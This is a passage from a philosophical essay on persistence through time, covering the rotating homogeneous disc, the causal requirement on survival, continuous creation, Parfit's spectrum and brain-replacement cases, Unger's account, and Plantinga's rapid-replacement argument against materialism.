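where *x(t)* is the segment's position at *t*. But *x(t + h)* has to be the position of that *same* segment a moment later. In a disc with uniform stuff everywhere, we can't fill in this value until we know which later segment that is. Hawley concludes that velocity at an instant is real, but that it is a matter of how a stage relates to certain other stages, in the way that being a table-leg is partly a matter of standing in the right relation to a table-top.

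Michael Tooley proposed instead that velocity is a real quantity that an object has at a time, namely whatever plays the role of velocity in the laws of motion. Zimmerman replied that the laws of motion are about how lasting things move, so they presuppose the persistence they were supposed to help explain. Lewis agreed that some ways of stating the relevant law failed. Appealing to a chain of stages connected by perfect likeness, for example, doesn't help, because in uniform stuff such chains run in every direction. But he thought Denis Robinson had already supplied a better answer. Robinson suggested that each point of matter has a quality with a direction, like an arrow, which guides where the matter's other qualities will appear next. The arrows determine the lines of causal dependence, which determine which later bit of matter continues which earlier one, and therefore whether the disc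 is spinning.

Robinson's proposal is attractive because it leaves nothing out of the record of each moment. Douglas Ehring objected with the example of a disc whose motion is partly a matter of chance. The arrows would make some later positions more probable than others, but they would not determine the definite rate at which the disc turns. Hawley considers this a powerful objection. Tooley responds that nothing in such a world would have a velocity.

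If the discs differ only in their past, perhaps because someone pushed one of them, then anyone who touches the spinning disc today feels the direct effect of a push from years ago, with nothing in between to carry it. Robinson called this "action at a (temporal) distance". Defining rotation by its effects has a problem too. Coffee dips in the middle when it rotates in a cup, and a spinning ball bulges at its equator, but a ball could also have that shape while standing still.

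One can also deny that there is any fact about whether the disc is spinning. Hawley adds another strange consequence. If a speck of dust landed on the disc, it would break the uniformity, and the disc would then have a definite rate of rotation, presumably at earlier times as well. So whether the disc has a definite rotation today would depend on whether dust ever lands on it.

Hawley's own solution is that the stages of a single thing stand in a further relation that doesn't follow from what each stage is like in itself. Many relations do follow from what the related things are like. If Jill is taller than Jack, their heights are enough to make it so. Distance is different, since exact replicas of Jill and Jack could be further apart. Hawley's relation is like distance in this respect, but it isn't a relation of space or time. She calls it non-supervenient and holds that it underlies immanent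 causation.

Zimmerman argued that using causation alone to connect the stages conflicts with a belief many philosophers hold, that there can be no causal difference without some non-causal difference, such as a difference in regularities or laws. The two discs seem to have no non-causal difference, so if causation distinguishes them, that belief is false. Hawley would rather add her relation than draw a general conclusion about causation from such an odd case. Her relation also explains why causal dependence holds between some stages and not others, and it accounts for Ehring's disc.

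The weakness of her solution is that we know this relation only by what it does. Saying that two stages belong to one segment because they stand in the relation that connects the stages of one segment explains little, although physicists have posited quantities on similar grounds. A believer in endurance can say more simply that the same segment is there at both times, so no relation between stages is needed. Armstrong found this intelligible too, and preferred relations between phases only because they let him believe in fewer things. *On the Persistence of Homogeneous Matter* objects to the whole debate and argues that features of classical mechanics defeat the disc argument against temporal parts.

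Even so, the disc rules out one explanation of the demon story, that a path filled with similar things fails to follow a single thing only because matter is missing. Such a path can fail even when all of the matter survives. The additional requirement could be a causal connection, a more basic relation beneath it, or identity itself.

### For and against a causal requirement

If the causal requirement holds for people, Ruth dies at noon in the cases where the new body arises by chance or is made by a creator who has never heard of her. Martin and Kolak's *Personal identity and causality* (1987) and Robert Elliot's *Personal identity and the causal continuity requirement* (1991) both examine the requirement as it applies to people.

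One can argue against the requirement by comparing a copy made from a record with one made by chance. Suppose the machine's saved record of Ruth turns out at noon to be corrupt. The machine places molecules at random, and they happen to land exactly where the intact record would have put them. The woman who goes on pouring the tea is the same in every respect as if the file had been sound, and she will live the same afternoon. It is hard to believe that Ruth's survival depends on the state of a file when it makes no difference to anything that happens afterwards.

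Part of the reply is that history often matters. As Hawley notes, the guitar that Elvis played is worth far more than an exact duplicate, though both are equally good to play. The woman's history also affects what is true of her mind. Ruth's wedding had no part in producing the wedding images in this woman's head, so on most accounts of memory they aren't memories of it. But the absence of real memories doesn't prove that Ruth has gone, because she could lose her real memories, acquire matching false ones and still be Ruth.

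The comparison seems to have more force against the *importance* of identity. Ruth may reasonably care more about what the new body is like than about how the machine produces it. A philosopher could accept this claim about what matters in survival and still hold that, when the file is corrupt, the person who benefits is somebody else.

Kolak (2004), in *Causal borders*, considers a broader causal proposal, on which an underlying causal connection makes all the changes a person undergoes *hers*, and two people are distinct because no such connection joins them. Kolak treats this as only an apparent obstacle to open individualism, the view that everyone is the same person. People constantly affect one another, as a teacher does a pupil, so a lack of causal influence in general could not be what separates them. A defender of the causal requirement needs to specify the right sort of causal connection.

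Carroll and Wentz raise a deeper puzzle. When we say a woman today is the girl of seventy years ago, we seem to mean numerical identity. But numerical identity has nothing to do with causes. Seven is the same number as the sum of three and four, and nothing causes this to be so. It is therefore unclear where a causal requirement on identity over time could come from. One possible answer is that the requirement is a necessary truth that we learn from experience, with no source in the concept of identity. Carroll and Wentz find this almost as disappointing as saying that the word "identity" has two meanings.

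The puzzle is less troubling if the causal requirement applies to *lasting* rather than to identity. Nothing causes Ruth to be Ruth, but something may well have to cause her to be there at one o'clock, and the requirement is that her having been there earlier is part of that cause. Vander Laan's statement of the immanent causation thesis has this form. Believers in temporal parts can answer differently. On Lewis's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the relation between the temporal parts of one thing isn't identity, so it could be causal.

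The best argument for the requirement is that it is difficult to find a substitute. Vander Laan asks what else could distinguish persistence from seamless replacement. The replacement has the same location, mass, shape, charge and mental state as the original, so none of these can. Even believers in temporal parts can adopt a version of the requirement restricted to human beings, on which a person's earlier existence is a cause of her later existence.

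But this argument by elimination assumes that there must be some informative difference between the two cases, which an anti-criterialist may deny. The thesis it supports also leaves open whether Ruth survives the machine. The body that the machine builds does depend on her, because without her there would have been nothing to scan. It is easier to test whether that kind of dependence is enough for survival when the copy appears somewhere else, as in teletransportation.

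### New particles from old

In the remaining version, the old matter directly causes the new, so the causal requirement doesn't count against the person's survival. McGinn nevertheless holds, in *Persistence Through Time*, that the result would be a new object.

McGinn holds that a material object persists as long as enough of its particles persist and stay together. Similarity isn't necessary, since objects change a great deal. It isn't sufficient either, even with a causal connection. If all the particles of a table cease to exist and a new set takes their place, the result is a second table just like the first, even if the first table's state caused the second's. McGinn adds that God or an evil demon might be doing this all the time, leaving us with only the illusion that tables last.

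Organisms are an obvious problem for this account because they routinely replace their particles. McGinn allows for this in a footnote, where he distinguishes gradual replacement from annihilating the particles and later putting a new arrangement in the same place. He also suggests that organisms may not be material objects at all, and are closer to form than to matter. But in Ruth's case no time passes between the old particles and the new, and her form is never absent. If animals are closer to form than to matter, it isn't clear why instantly replacing an animal's matter should destroy it.

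McGinn also declines to apply the account to people. In his view, a self is not a body, and nobody knows what a self's parts would be or how they would have to stay together. He concludes that the persistence of persons is a mystery. So even if McGinn is right that Ruth's body comes to an end at noon, his account doesn't settle whether Ruth survives.

It is also unclear what makes the new particles new, a difficulty that applies to tables as well. Until noon, a carbon atom occupies a certain place in Ruth's thumb. From noon on, an atom just like it is there, with no gap between them, and the earlier atom caused the later one. An atom that carries on through noon could be described in nearly the same words. If an unbroken path, likeness and direct causation are enough to make something persist, then the atom after noon *is* the atom before noon, and the same goes for all the others. In that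 case, nothing has ceased to exist or come into existence, so no replacement has occurred.

So anyone who agrees with McGinn must hold that particles persist because of something more than their paths, properties and causes. McGinn explains the persistence of tables by that of particles, but he doesn't explain the persistence of particles. He could reply that a fundamental particle just persists or doesn't, and that explanation has to stop somewhere. This is a respectable position, but it makes his objection depend on further facts about particles. Someone who doubts that there are such facts will say that a replacement is genuine only if the causal connection breaks or takes the wrong route.

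The story of the two demons avoids this difficulty. In that story, the later atoms don't causally depend on the earlier ones, so we have a reason to count them as new that doesn't presuppose the answer.

### Whether there is any criterion to find

Some philosophers think the search for such a reason is misguided. In *There Are No Criteria of Identity Over Time* (1998), Trenton Merricks argues for anti-criterialism, the view that no informative conditions are both necessary and sufficient for persistence. Simon Langford has since defended the view. Sider notes that it appeals to some dualists, who think a person is or has a soul, though one can hold it without being a dualist.

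An anti-criterialist can treat an unbroken path and a causal connection as *evidence* that a thing has persisted, and this evidence will nearly always be good. But when old matter directly causes new, an anti-criterialist may say that Ruth could carry on or someone exactly like her could take over, with the same paths, properties and causes in either case.

Vander Laan distinguishes anti-criterialism from a stronger view he calls the "no account" theory, which denies that there is even an informative *necessary* condition that persistence meets and replacement doesn't. An anti-criterialist can accept such conditions and deny only that any list of conditions guarantees survival. She might hold that causation is necessary for survival, so that Ruth dies in the demon story. Another might think that a person is essentially human, which would rule out her survival as a teapot but leave many other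 cases open.

One argument for the "no account" theory, adapted from an argument for anti-criterialism, is that it is the default, because proposed criteria keep running into counterexamples and we should not believe in a hidden condition without a reason to. Vander Laan answers that many people already have one, since the causal requirement seems right to them. This is enough to show that the theory is not the default, but not to refute it.

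The meaning of "informative" is also unsettled. Theists believe that a proposition is true if and only if God knows it. An atheist who came to accept this would learn a good deal, but it doesn't explain what truth is. Vander Laan lists several senses of "informative," and whether a given condition of persistence conflicts with anti-criterialism depends on which sense is meant.

The main problem with going without a criterion concerns what we could know. If identity didn't have to follow anything we can trace, a duplicate could have replaced Ruth in bed last night, and her body's history would look the same. Unbroken paths and causal connections would also be strange evidence of identity, since nobody has ever independently checked that they accompany it. An anti-criterialist can answer that everyone faces sceptical possibilities like this, and that a criterion would remove the worry only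 if we already had grounds to believe it. I think someone could accept this answer for the sake of argument and still prefer a theory on which identity depends on something.

### If God remakes everything at each moment

The medieval doctrine of successive creations puts the whole world in Ruth's position. Thomas Aquinas held that created things depend on God's power at every moment and would cease to exist without it. René Descartes wrote in 1641 that preserving a thing at each moment takes the same power and action as creating it anew, and he thought the two differ only conceptually. Swartz quotes both in discussing the doctrine.

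In 1758 the American theologian Jonathan Edwards stated the doctrine in its strictest form. He wrote that a created thing's existence at any moment is "not merely in part from God, but wholly from him". He concluded that God's upholding of the world is equivalent to creating it out of nothing at each moment. Vander Laan reserves the name "continuous creation" for this strict form and doesn't apply it to the view of Aquinas, who thought that God preserves some things by means of other created things. People often use the name for any view on which God keeps the world in existence, so arguments against the strict form and arguments against the broader view are easily confused.

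Combined with the causal requirement, the strict doctrine has a startling result:

1. If a created thing exists at any time after its first moment, its existence then depends causally on its having existed earlier.
2. God is the sole cause of a created thing's existence at every moment.
3. Therefore no created thing exists after its first moment.

The argument is valid. If God alone accounts for Ruth's existence at one o'clock, then her existence at noon contributes nothing to it, and the causal requirement implies that the woman at one o'clock is someone else.

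Giving created things some causal power doesn't defeat the argument above, because its second premise is only about existence. Occasionalists deny created things any causal power, and hold that when a flame seems to heat water, God does the heating and the flame is merely the occasion for it. The philosopher Philip Quinn developed a version of continuous creation that Vander Laan thinks avoids occasionalism. For Quinn, God's will is the total and only cause of each thing's *existing* at each moment, but created things can still cause one another's *properties*. When a match heats water, God provides the water and the match provides the heat.

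So a theist who believes that people last from one moment to the next has to reject one of the two premises. She might reject the causal requirement as stated and appeal to properties instead. An apple might persist because its earlier firmness and sweetness cause its later firmness and sweetness, while God causes it to exist. Vander Laan thinks this is consistent but needs a lot more work. Things affect one another's properties all the time without becoming one another, as when air cools water. Requiring similarity as well would help, but similarity comes in degrees and identity doesn't. It would also mean that nothing could survive a sudden, radical change, which isn't obviously impossible.

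A bolder option is what Vander Laan calls the divine fiat theory. On this theory, Ruth persists if God intends that *she* exist at the next moment, and is replaced by a duplicate if God intends only that someone just like her exist. Just as someone can believe in creation without holding that God could create a spherical cube, someone can accept divine fiat and still hold that some things, such as a poached egg, couldn't be Ruth.

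The theory may still seem empty, because it is unclear how intending that Ruth persist differs from intending that a duplicate replace her, unless persistence and replacement already differ in some other way. Vander Laan replies that the theory states what has to happen for a thing to persist, much as the doctrine of creation out of nothing states what had to happen for there to be a world, and isn't meant to analyse the *concept* of persistence, which we already understand well enough. This answers the charge of emptiness, but the theory still allows two possible histories that are alike in every created respect, with Ruth alive in one and dead in the other. Anti-criterialism allows this too, and anyone who found it hard to accept there will have the same difficulty here.

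The other choice is to keep the causal requirement and give up the strict doctrine. God must still do more than permit things to go on existing, since permission involves doing nothing and most believers in divine conservation think that God does something. Vander Laan sketches a theory on which God wills that if a thing exists at one time with certain powers, then it exists at the next. Ruth's existence at one o'clock then depends on God, since she would have ceased to exist without this decree. It also depends on her having existed at noon, since the decree by itself doesn't produce anybody.

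## Replacing part of a person: Parfit's range of cases

Ruth lost all her matter at noon, whereas people ordinarily lose theirs gradually. Surgeons might also replace part of a body at once, and Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a range of such operations that he called the Physical Spectrum. In each one, the surgeons replace a certain proportion of the cells in someone's brain and body with exact duplicates. The proportion is 1 percent near one end of the range, 50 percent in the middle, and 99 percent near the other end. In the last case, they destroy the whole brain and body and later build a replica from new organic matter.

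These operations are alternatives, so a patient who gets duplicates of half her cells gets them all at once, without having the smaller operations first. Parfit accepts that someone could come to consist entirely of new matter through a long series of small changes, as a ship does after fifty years of repairs, as long as the brain and body kept working. The last case is different because no brain or body continues through it.

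The smallest operation is modest, since a body replaces roughly 1 percent of its cells on an ordinary day. But the surgeons would also replace cells in the brain. Parfit assumes that a person's whole psychology depends on the states of her brain cells. If so, every patient in the range wakes with the same memories, plans and character she had before.

### From one cell to all of them

Parfit devised these cases in reply to Bernard Williams, who imagined a torturer giving his victim Napoleon's memories before inflicting pain. Most people in the victim's position would still dread the pain, which suggests that they expect to survive losing their own memories. Sauchelli, in *Introduction to Part Three*, presents the change as a row of switches, each adding only a few memories and a minor character trait, too little to end anybody's life. Williams concluded that physical continuity is a better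 criterion of identity than psychological continuity. Parfit answered that similar reasoning counts against physical continuity too.

Suppose the surgeons always replace Ruth's cells in the same order. Let *N* be the number of cells in her body, and let *S(k)* stand for "Ruth survives an operation that replaces the first *k* cells".

1. *S(k)* is true when *k* is 1 percent of *N* or less.
2. *S(N)* is false, because the replica is someone else exactly like Ruth.
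3. If *S(k)* is either true or false for every *k*, there is some *k* for which *S(k)* is true and *S(k + 1)* is false.
4. One extra cell cannot make the difference between Ruth's waking up and someone else's waking up in her place.
5. So either *S(k)* is neither true nor false for some values of *k*, or one of the first two claims is wrong.

The third step follows because a list that starts with "true" and ends with "false" has to change somewhere. The argument has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does.

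The same question arises even if Ruth's survival depends only on some crucial part of her brain, because the surgeons could replace 10 percent of that part, or 50 percent.

### A hidden boundary, survival throughout, or survival nowhere

Anyone who accepts the first two claims and insists on a yes or no in every case must accept that there is a critical number of cells. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, though not incoherent, partly because no experiment could reveal the number. If half a volunteer's cells were replaced, the person who woke up would be convinced that she had survived, whether she was the volunteer or a mere replica.

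Some philosophers think all vague words have hidden boundaries of this kind. On this epistemic view of vagueness, a heap stops being a heap at an exact number of grains, and we cannot discover that number. A hidden boundary for people would then be nothing unusual. But defenders of this view generally think that the boundary of "heap" depends on how people use the word. If Ruth's boundary depended in the same way on how people use "same person", it would be strange for her to dread one operation and welcome another that replaced one cell fewer. Parfit objects on similar grounds to settling the boundary by decision. We could agree to call the patient Ruth up to 50 percent replacement, but it would be irrational for her to treat our choice as the difference between life and death.

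A second option is to say that the replica is Ruth, and that she survives every operation in the range. Parfit thinks most people find this the least implausible answer. It implies that psychological continuity is enough for survival, even without its normal cause, the continued existence of a brain. Anyone who accepts this answer must therefore also say that Ruth survives when surgeons destroy her and make a copy from a record.

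Parfit tries to rule out this option with another range of cases, the Combined Spectrum, in which the new cells are not duplicates. Scientists have recorded the state of every cell in Greta Garbo's body when she was 30, and surgeons use the record to replace some of Ruth's cells with cells like Garbo's. After a small operation, the patient is much like Ruth but has a few apparent memories of Garbo's life and a new enjoyment of acting. At the far end of the range, the surgeons destroy Ruth's body and make a replica of Garbo with no connection to Ruth. Nobody could plausibly say that Ruth survives this last operation. So there must be either a sharp boundary somewhere in the range or some operations for which the question of whether Ruth survives has no answer.

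This argument seems to support indeterminacy in general better than it supports indeterminacy in the Physical Spectrum. Someone could accept that there is no fact about whether Ruth survives becoming half like Garbo and still hold that she survives any replacement by exact duplicates, because her psychology continues in full.

Ruth might also survive none of the operations. On the strict view that nothing outlives the loss of a part, even the 1 percent operation ends her existence, but so does the loss of parts on any ordinary day. A more radical possibility is that Ruth never existed. Parfit quotes Buddhist texts according to which there are thoughts, actions and bodies but no persons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Peter Unger (1979) among philosophers who held that we don't exist. Parfit thinks this goes too far. There were never any witches, only persecuted women, but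 it doesn't follow that there are no nations just because a nation consists of people living together on a territory.

### When the question is empty

Parfit holds that it is neither true nor false that the patient is Ruth after an operation in the middle of the range. This follows from a view he calls reductionism, on which a person is nothing over and above a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. On this view, there is no further thing, such as a soul, whose presence or absence could settle whether the patient is Ruth.

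Parfit also calls the question "empty", a stronger claim. Someone who knows which cells the surgeons replaced, and how the patient's mind relates to Ruth's, already knows everything that happened. "She is Ruth" and "she is someone exactly like Ruth" are two descriptions of the same course of events. *The Unimportance of Identity* compares the case to an audio system after its owner has replaced half the components. The owner can ask whether it is still the same system, but there is nothing left to find out about the equipment. We could settle the question for legal purposes by deciding that it is the same system if the new parts cost less than half the original price, but we would not be discovering anything.

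Parfit thinks some questions we can't answer are not empty. Suppose biologists know everything about an injured insect's behaviour and nervous system, and still don't know whether its wriggling means it is in pain. Parfit finds it incredible that this should be a question about words, because being in pain and feeling nothing are really different states. He thinks the two descriptions of Ruth's operation don't differ in this way.

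We can accept that the answer is indeterminate without accepting that the question is empty. In a fine mist, it may be neither definitely raining nor definitely not raining, and someone who says so has correctly answered the question of whether it is raining. "Neither definitely Ruth nor definitely not" might likewise be an informative answer, and Ruth might reasonably care about it. Parfit needs a further argument about what matters in survival to show that she would be wrong to care.

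### The reply that identity is always determinate

Many people find it impossible to apply any of this to themselves. If the patient will be in pain after the operation, it seems that Ruth will either feel that pain or not. Richard Swinburne, who holds that a person is a soul joined to a living body, took reductionism to imply that such a pain would be partly Ruth's, which he thought made no sense. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, agreed that this makes no sense but denied that reductionism implies it. A person can be partly in pain, as when she drifts in and out of consciousness, but a pain that someone fully feels can't be partly Ruth's.

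Pomona College's course notes *Problems of Philosophy* (2023) state a similar objection as an argument. If the patient sees a white room and it is indeterminate whether Ruth is the patient, then it is also indeterminate whether Ruth sees a white room. But it cannot be indeterminate whether someone sees a white room, so there must be a fact about whether Ruth is the patient.

A reductionist can accept that *someone* certainly sees the room. The patient has an experience as clear as any other, but it is indeterminate whether the name "Ruth" applies to her. The argument seems compelling because we imagine the white room from the inside, which already supposes that we are there to see it.

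Gareth Evans argued in 1978 that indeterminate identity is impossible for any object. Applied to Ruth, his argument begins by supposing that it is indeterminate whether she is the patient who wakes. The patient then has the property of being indeterminately identical to Ruth. Ruth lacks this property, because it is determinate that Ruth is Ruth. One thing can't both have and lack a property, so Ruth and the patient are two people, which contradicts the supposition that it was indeterminate whether they were the same person.

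A common reply is that the argument works only if each name picks out exactly one thing. Perhaps there are several candidates for being Ruth, one of which ends with the operation while another continues through it, and our use of the name doesn't determine which one it refers to. The indeterminacy would then lie in the name, and the argument would fail. This reply suits believers in temporal parts, who already think there are longer and shorter stretches of a human life. Someone who thinks only one person was lying on the operating table will find it harder to accept. Parfit also thinks the argument can be answered, and adds that if it can't, we should stipulate a boundary, which would have no importance of its own.

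Believers in souls can defend determinacy more directly. Parfit (1999), in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, holds that the question of whether we survive could always have a yes-or-no answer only if our survival involved some simple, ultimate substance, such as the purely mental self Descartes believed in. He thinks such things might have existed, but that we have good evidence that they don't. If a soul carried a person's memories and character, then at some point in the Combined Spectrum, replacing a few more cells should destroy all psychological continuity with Ruth at once, and surgeons could find that point. But brain damage affects people's minds by degrees, which suggests that the brain itself carries their psychology.

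That is good evidence against a soul that stores memories, but weaker evidence against one that only has the experiences while the brain supplies their content. Ruth's soul might leave and another take its place somewhere around 50 percent, and neither a surgeon nor the patient could notice any change. This reply raises the same worry as anti-criterialism, since souls could also change places overnight.

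Other philosophers want determinate identity without souls. Williams thought that we can't even conceive of its being indeterminate whether we survive, but also that people are nothing beyond their bodies. Parfit considers this combination indefensible, because nothing about cells could determine where the boundary between survival and death lies. An anti-criterialist such as Merricks would question whether anything has to determine it. If a person's survival needn't consist in anything else, there could be a definite answer in every case without any difference in the cells to explain it. The Physical Spectrum doesn't refute this view, but it shows that, if the view is true, Ruth could survive one operation and die in a neighbouring one that differs by a single cell, with nothing to explain why.

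### A hundred operations in two orders

In an appendix to the same book, Parfit describes two cases in which a surgeon replaces a person's whole brain. He directs them at Thomas Nagel's suggestion that a person is her brain and that identity is what matters in survival. In both, all of Ruth's brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill her, and a surgeon has replicas exactly like them but without the defect.

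In Case One, the surgeon performs a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting a replica of that part. In Case Two, he removes all hundred parts before inserting any replicas. In both cases, the final brain consists of the same new cells in the same arrangement.

Parfit assumes that a brain can survive the gradual replacement of all its parts, as the rest of the body does. So Ruth's brain survives when the surgeon alternates between removing a part and inserting its replica, because each new part joins what then counts as her brain. When the surgeon empties the skull first, there is no brain for the replicas to join, and Ruth ends up with a different one. Parfit compares this with a club of fifty members whose rules let it admit someone only in the presence of forty-nine existing members. The club can survive a complete change of membership if members leave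 and join one at a time, but if all fifty resign together, nobody can ever join and the club ceases to exist.

Anyone who accepts that Ruth survives the loss of a hundredth of her brain has a reason to accept that she survives the alternating operations. If the patient after each operation is the same person as the patient before it, then by the transitivity of identity the patient after the hundredth operation is Ruth. This argument doesn't apply to replacing all hundred parts at once. The proportion of new matter at the end therefore can't determine whether she survives.

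On Nagel's view, Ruth lives in Case One and dies in Case Two. Parfit cannot believe that her survival could depend on the order in which a surgeon removes and inserts the parts. The order could matter if survival were like a sacred power that one priest could pass to another only by touch, but he thinks contact between the old parts and the new passes on nothing like that. He concludes that either a person isn't her brain or identity isn't what matters.

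In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit supports this with the Argument from Below. If one fact just consists in certain others, it can matter only if those others matter. In Case Two, Ruth's ceasing to exist just consists in the surgeon's removing all the old parts before inserting any new ones, and nobody would care about that for its own sake. Mark Johnston replied that the underlying facts can get their importance from the fact they make up, so that the order of the steps matters because it determines whether Ruth survives. He added that if physicalism is true, everything consists in facts about particles, none of which matters in itself, so Parfit's argument would imply that nothing matters. Parfit answers that by "consists in" he means a closer relation. Someone who knows the facts about Ruth's brain and mind, and understands the word "person", can work out whether she survives, but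 nobody could work out the facts about her life from the motions of particles and a knowledge of English.

A better objection to Parfit's description of the cases is that calling the difference one of order makes it sound trivial, when the order has physical effects. A choir can keep singing through a long piece if its singers are replaced one at a time, but the music stops if they all leave before the new singers come on. When the surgeon alternates, each new part joins a brain that still works and whose activity can shape what the new part does next. When he removes everything first, for a time no brain exists, and only the replicas and whatever record he used to make them preserve anything of Ruth's mind. In the terms used earlier, the alternating operations leave room for immanent causation, while Case Two relies entirely on causation through a record.

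This objection is good but needs qualifying. In both cases the surgeon must make the replicas from some knowledge of the originals, so even when he alternates, any memory that depends on the fine structure of one hundredth of the brain reaches its replacement through a record. The new part takes on structure directly from the rest of the brain only by working alongside it. Much of the final brain's structure could therefore come from Ruth's own life during the treatment if he allowed a year between operations, but very little would if he allowed no time.

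The two cases are also the ends of a range, because the surgeon could remove two, ten or fifty parts at a time before inserting their replicas. People have survived with the use of only half a brain, so Ruth might well survive a treatment in two halves. Somewhere between fifty and a hundred parts removed, too little remains to support a mind, though there is probably no exact number at which this happens. So the objection gives a reason to treat Case One and Case Two differently, but the boundary between them is still vague.

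### Unger on continuous physical realisation

By 1990 Unger was defending an account of how people survive, and this physical difference is central to it. In *Identity, Consciousness and Value*, he argues that a person continues to exist only if something physical continuously realises her core mental capacities, such as those to be conscious, reason and form simple intentions. The physical structure that gives someone these capacities realises them, and in people that structure is the brain. Almost everyone has these core capacities, however much their memories and characters differ. Ruth could therefore lose all her memories and still exist, and someone could have all her memories without being her.

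In his *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value*, Unger describes the account as "psychologically aimed" and "physically based", and says that Parfit, David Lewis, Robert Nozick and Sydney Shoemaker "vastly" underrated physical continuity. He thinks the account holds given that our present view of the world is broadly correct, rather than by definition.

On this account, Ruth should survive the hundred operations if the surgeon alternates between removing and replacing parts of her brain. Ninety-nine hundredths of the brain remain each time, which would normally be enough to realise her core capacities, and the surgeon inserts the replica part before removing anything more. An anaesthetic doesn't interrupt this, because an unconscious person's brain still has the structure that makes her capable of consciousness. In Case Two, the surgeon removes the whole brain before inserting any replica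 parts, so nothing realises Ruth's capacities for a while, and the new brain doesn't develop out of the old one. She therefore dies, and for the same reason she doesn't survive the last case of the Physical Spectrum.

Unger's account also shows why a percentage alone describes the intermediate cases poorly. Surgeons could replace half of Ruth's brain by exchanging one whole hemisphere or every other neuron. The hemisphere left after the first operation might realise her core capacities by itself, whereas the neurons left after the second could do nothing without the new ones around them. Both operations count as 50 percent in Parfit's range, but only the first clearly preserves something that could support her mind. Still, mental capacities and the continuity of whatever realises them both come in degrees, so Unger's account narrows the range of unclear cases but does not eliminate it.

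In *The Survival of the Sentient*, Unger (2000) tests what people really believe about their survival by asking whether someone thinking only of herself would accept considerable pain before a procedure to spare the person who comes out of it far worse pain. Almost anyone would accept it before receiving an artificial heart. If she were going to exchange brains with her identical twin, she would accept the pain to spare the person who ended up with her brain, but not to spare the person who ended up with her old body and her twin's brain. Unger takes this as evidence that we believe we go where our brains go.

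The test is less useful for Parfit's two cases. Parfit would presumably accept the pain in both, since he thinks the order of the steps can't matter. Unger could take this as a sign that Parfit believes, deep down, that he would survive both, but Parfit would say he was rationally concerned for someone who might not be him. The test can't settle this disagreement, because it assumes that self-interested concern follows identity. Someone could also agree with Unger about what survival is but value it less. She might prefer having a healthy replica carry on in her place to surviving with severe brain damage.

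Unger treats the gradual replacement of matter separately from assimilation, the process by which new matter becomes part of the thing that realises a person's mind. A surgeon who alternates slowly gives each new part time to be assimilated, but one who alternates fast enough may not. Plantinga's argument against materialism, in which the whole replacement takes less than a microsecond, depends on that possibility.

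## Rapid replacement piece by piece: Plantinga's argument

Plantinga imagines that he is reading the comics when God replaces every cell in his body with another of the same kind and annihilates the originals, all in about a microsecond. He thinks that he could go on reading throughout, but that his body could not survive so fast a replacement. If both claims are true, he is not his body.

Plantinga published the argument in 2006 as a case against materialism, the view that people are wholly material things. Wierenga, in *Cartesian and Neo-Cartesian Arguments for Dualism*, traces it to a 1974 passage, which already suggested that someone could acquire a new body piece by piece or all at once. In the later version, Plantinga explains why the speed of replacement matters.

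### The steps of the argument

With Ruth holding the newspaper, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is possible that God replaces all the cells in Ruth's body before any of the new cells has had time to become part of it, and that Ruth exists throughout.
2. Her body cannot survive a replacement as fast as that.
3. So it is possible that Ruth exists at a time when her body does not.
4. It is not possible that her body exists at a time when her body does not.
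5. If Ruth were her body, everything true of her would be true of it.
6. So Ruth is not her body.

The fifth step relies on a principle known as Leibniz's law.

Arguments of this form can fail when they pick something out by a description that might not have been true of it. Wierenga has one sister, who is younger than he is. He could have existed without her, so it is possible that he exists and his sister's older brother does not, yet he is in fact his sister's older brother. Plantinga avoids this problem by giving his body a proper name, "B", so that the argument is about that particular thing however we describe it. "Her body" in the steps above should work the same way.

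The annihilation also has a purpose. If the old cells survived somewhere, someone could say that the body still existed in scattered form.

Plantinga thinks that parallel arguments show that a person isn't her brain either, or any other object made of the same matter. These arguments don't rule out Roderick Chisholm's suggestion that a person might be a microscopic particle somewhere inside the brain. If she were, Ruth would cease to exist when God annihilated the cell that contained her, and the first step would be false. Wierenga knows of nobody who accepts this view, but he admits that it may be hard to refute.

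### Replacement time and assimilation time

The second step needs a defence, because people ordinarily survive the replacement of nearly all their matter, and it is not obvious why faster replacement should be any different.

Plantinga answers that "speed kills". A cell in the right place inside Ruth isn't yet part of her body, just as a goldfish she has just swallowed isn't. To become a part, it has to draw nourishment from the blood and work with other cells, and a neuron also has to send and respond to electrical signals. Assimilation time is the time a new part needs to take up this causal role. Replacement time runs from the start of the first replacement to the end of the last.

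Van Inwagen (2007), in *Plantinga's Replacement Argument*, accepts this part of the case and illustrates it with an eye transplant. Even if a surgeon could put the eye in its socket instantly, it wouldn't be part of the patient at that instant, because becoming a part is a causal process and causal processes take time.

The speed of light sets a minimum for assimilation time, but replacement time has no minimum, because God could always replace the cells faster. All the old cells could therefore be replaced before any new cell had joined the body, which would leave the body with no cells. The new cells would soon begin to work together, but they would form a new body because the old one would no longer exist.

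This is the extreme case. Suppose that God works at a steady rate and takes a time *r* over the whole body, while each new cell needs a time *a* to join. The share of cells that are in place but not yet assimilated then rises to a maximum of

a / r

and reaches 100 percent if *r* is no longer than *a*. A long replacement leaves only a few newcomers waiting at any moment, while a short one leaves many.

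This share depends on what must happen before a new cell is assimilated. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, but a fast nerve signal, at 100 metres a second, travels a tenth of a millimetre. The table gives the largest share of unassimilated cells in a body 1.7 metres tall under three assumptions about what assimilation requires.

| What a new cell has to wait for | Assimilation time | Replacement in a microsecond | Replacement in a blink (0.3 seconds) | Replacement in a day |
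|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light to cross the body | 6 nanoseconds | 0.6% | almost none | almost none |
| A fast nerve signal to cross the body | 17 milliseconds | 100% | 6% | almost none |
| Blood to go round the body once | about a minute | 100% | 100% | 0.07% |

For cells and organs, the relevant measure seems to be the speed at which cells feed one another and pass messages, which is slower than the speed of light. Van Inwagen thinks that the known rates of chemical reactions are enough to show that an eye needs more than a microsecond to join a body. If the speed of light were the right measure, Ruth's body could probably survive a replacement that took a microsecond, and God would have to finish within a few nanoseconds to destroy it.

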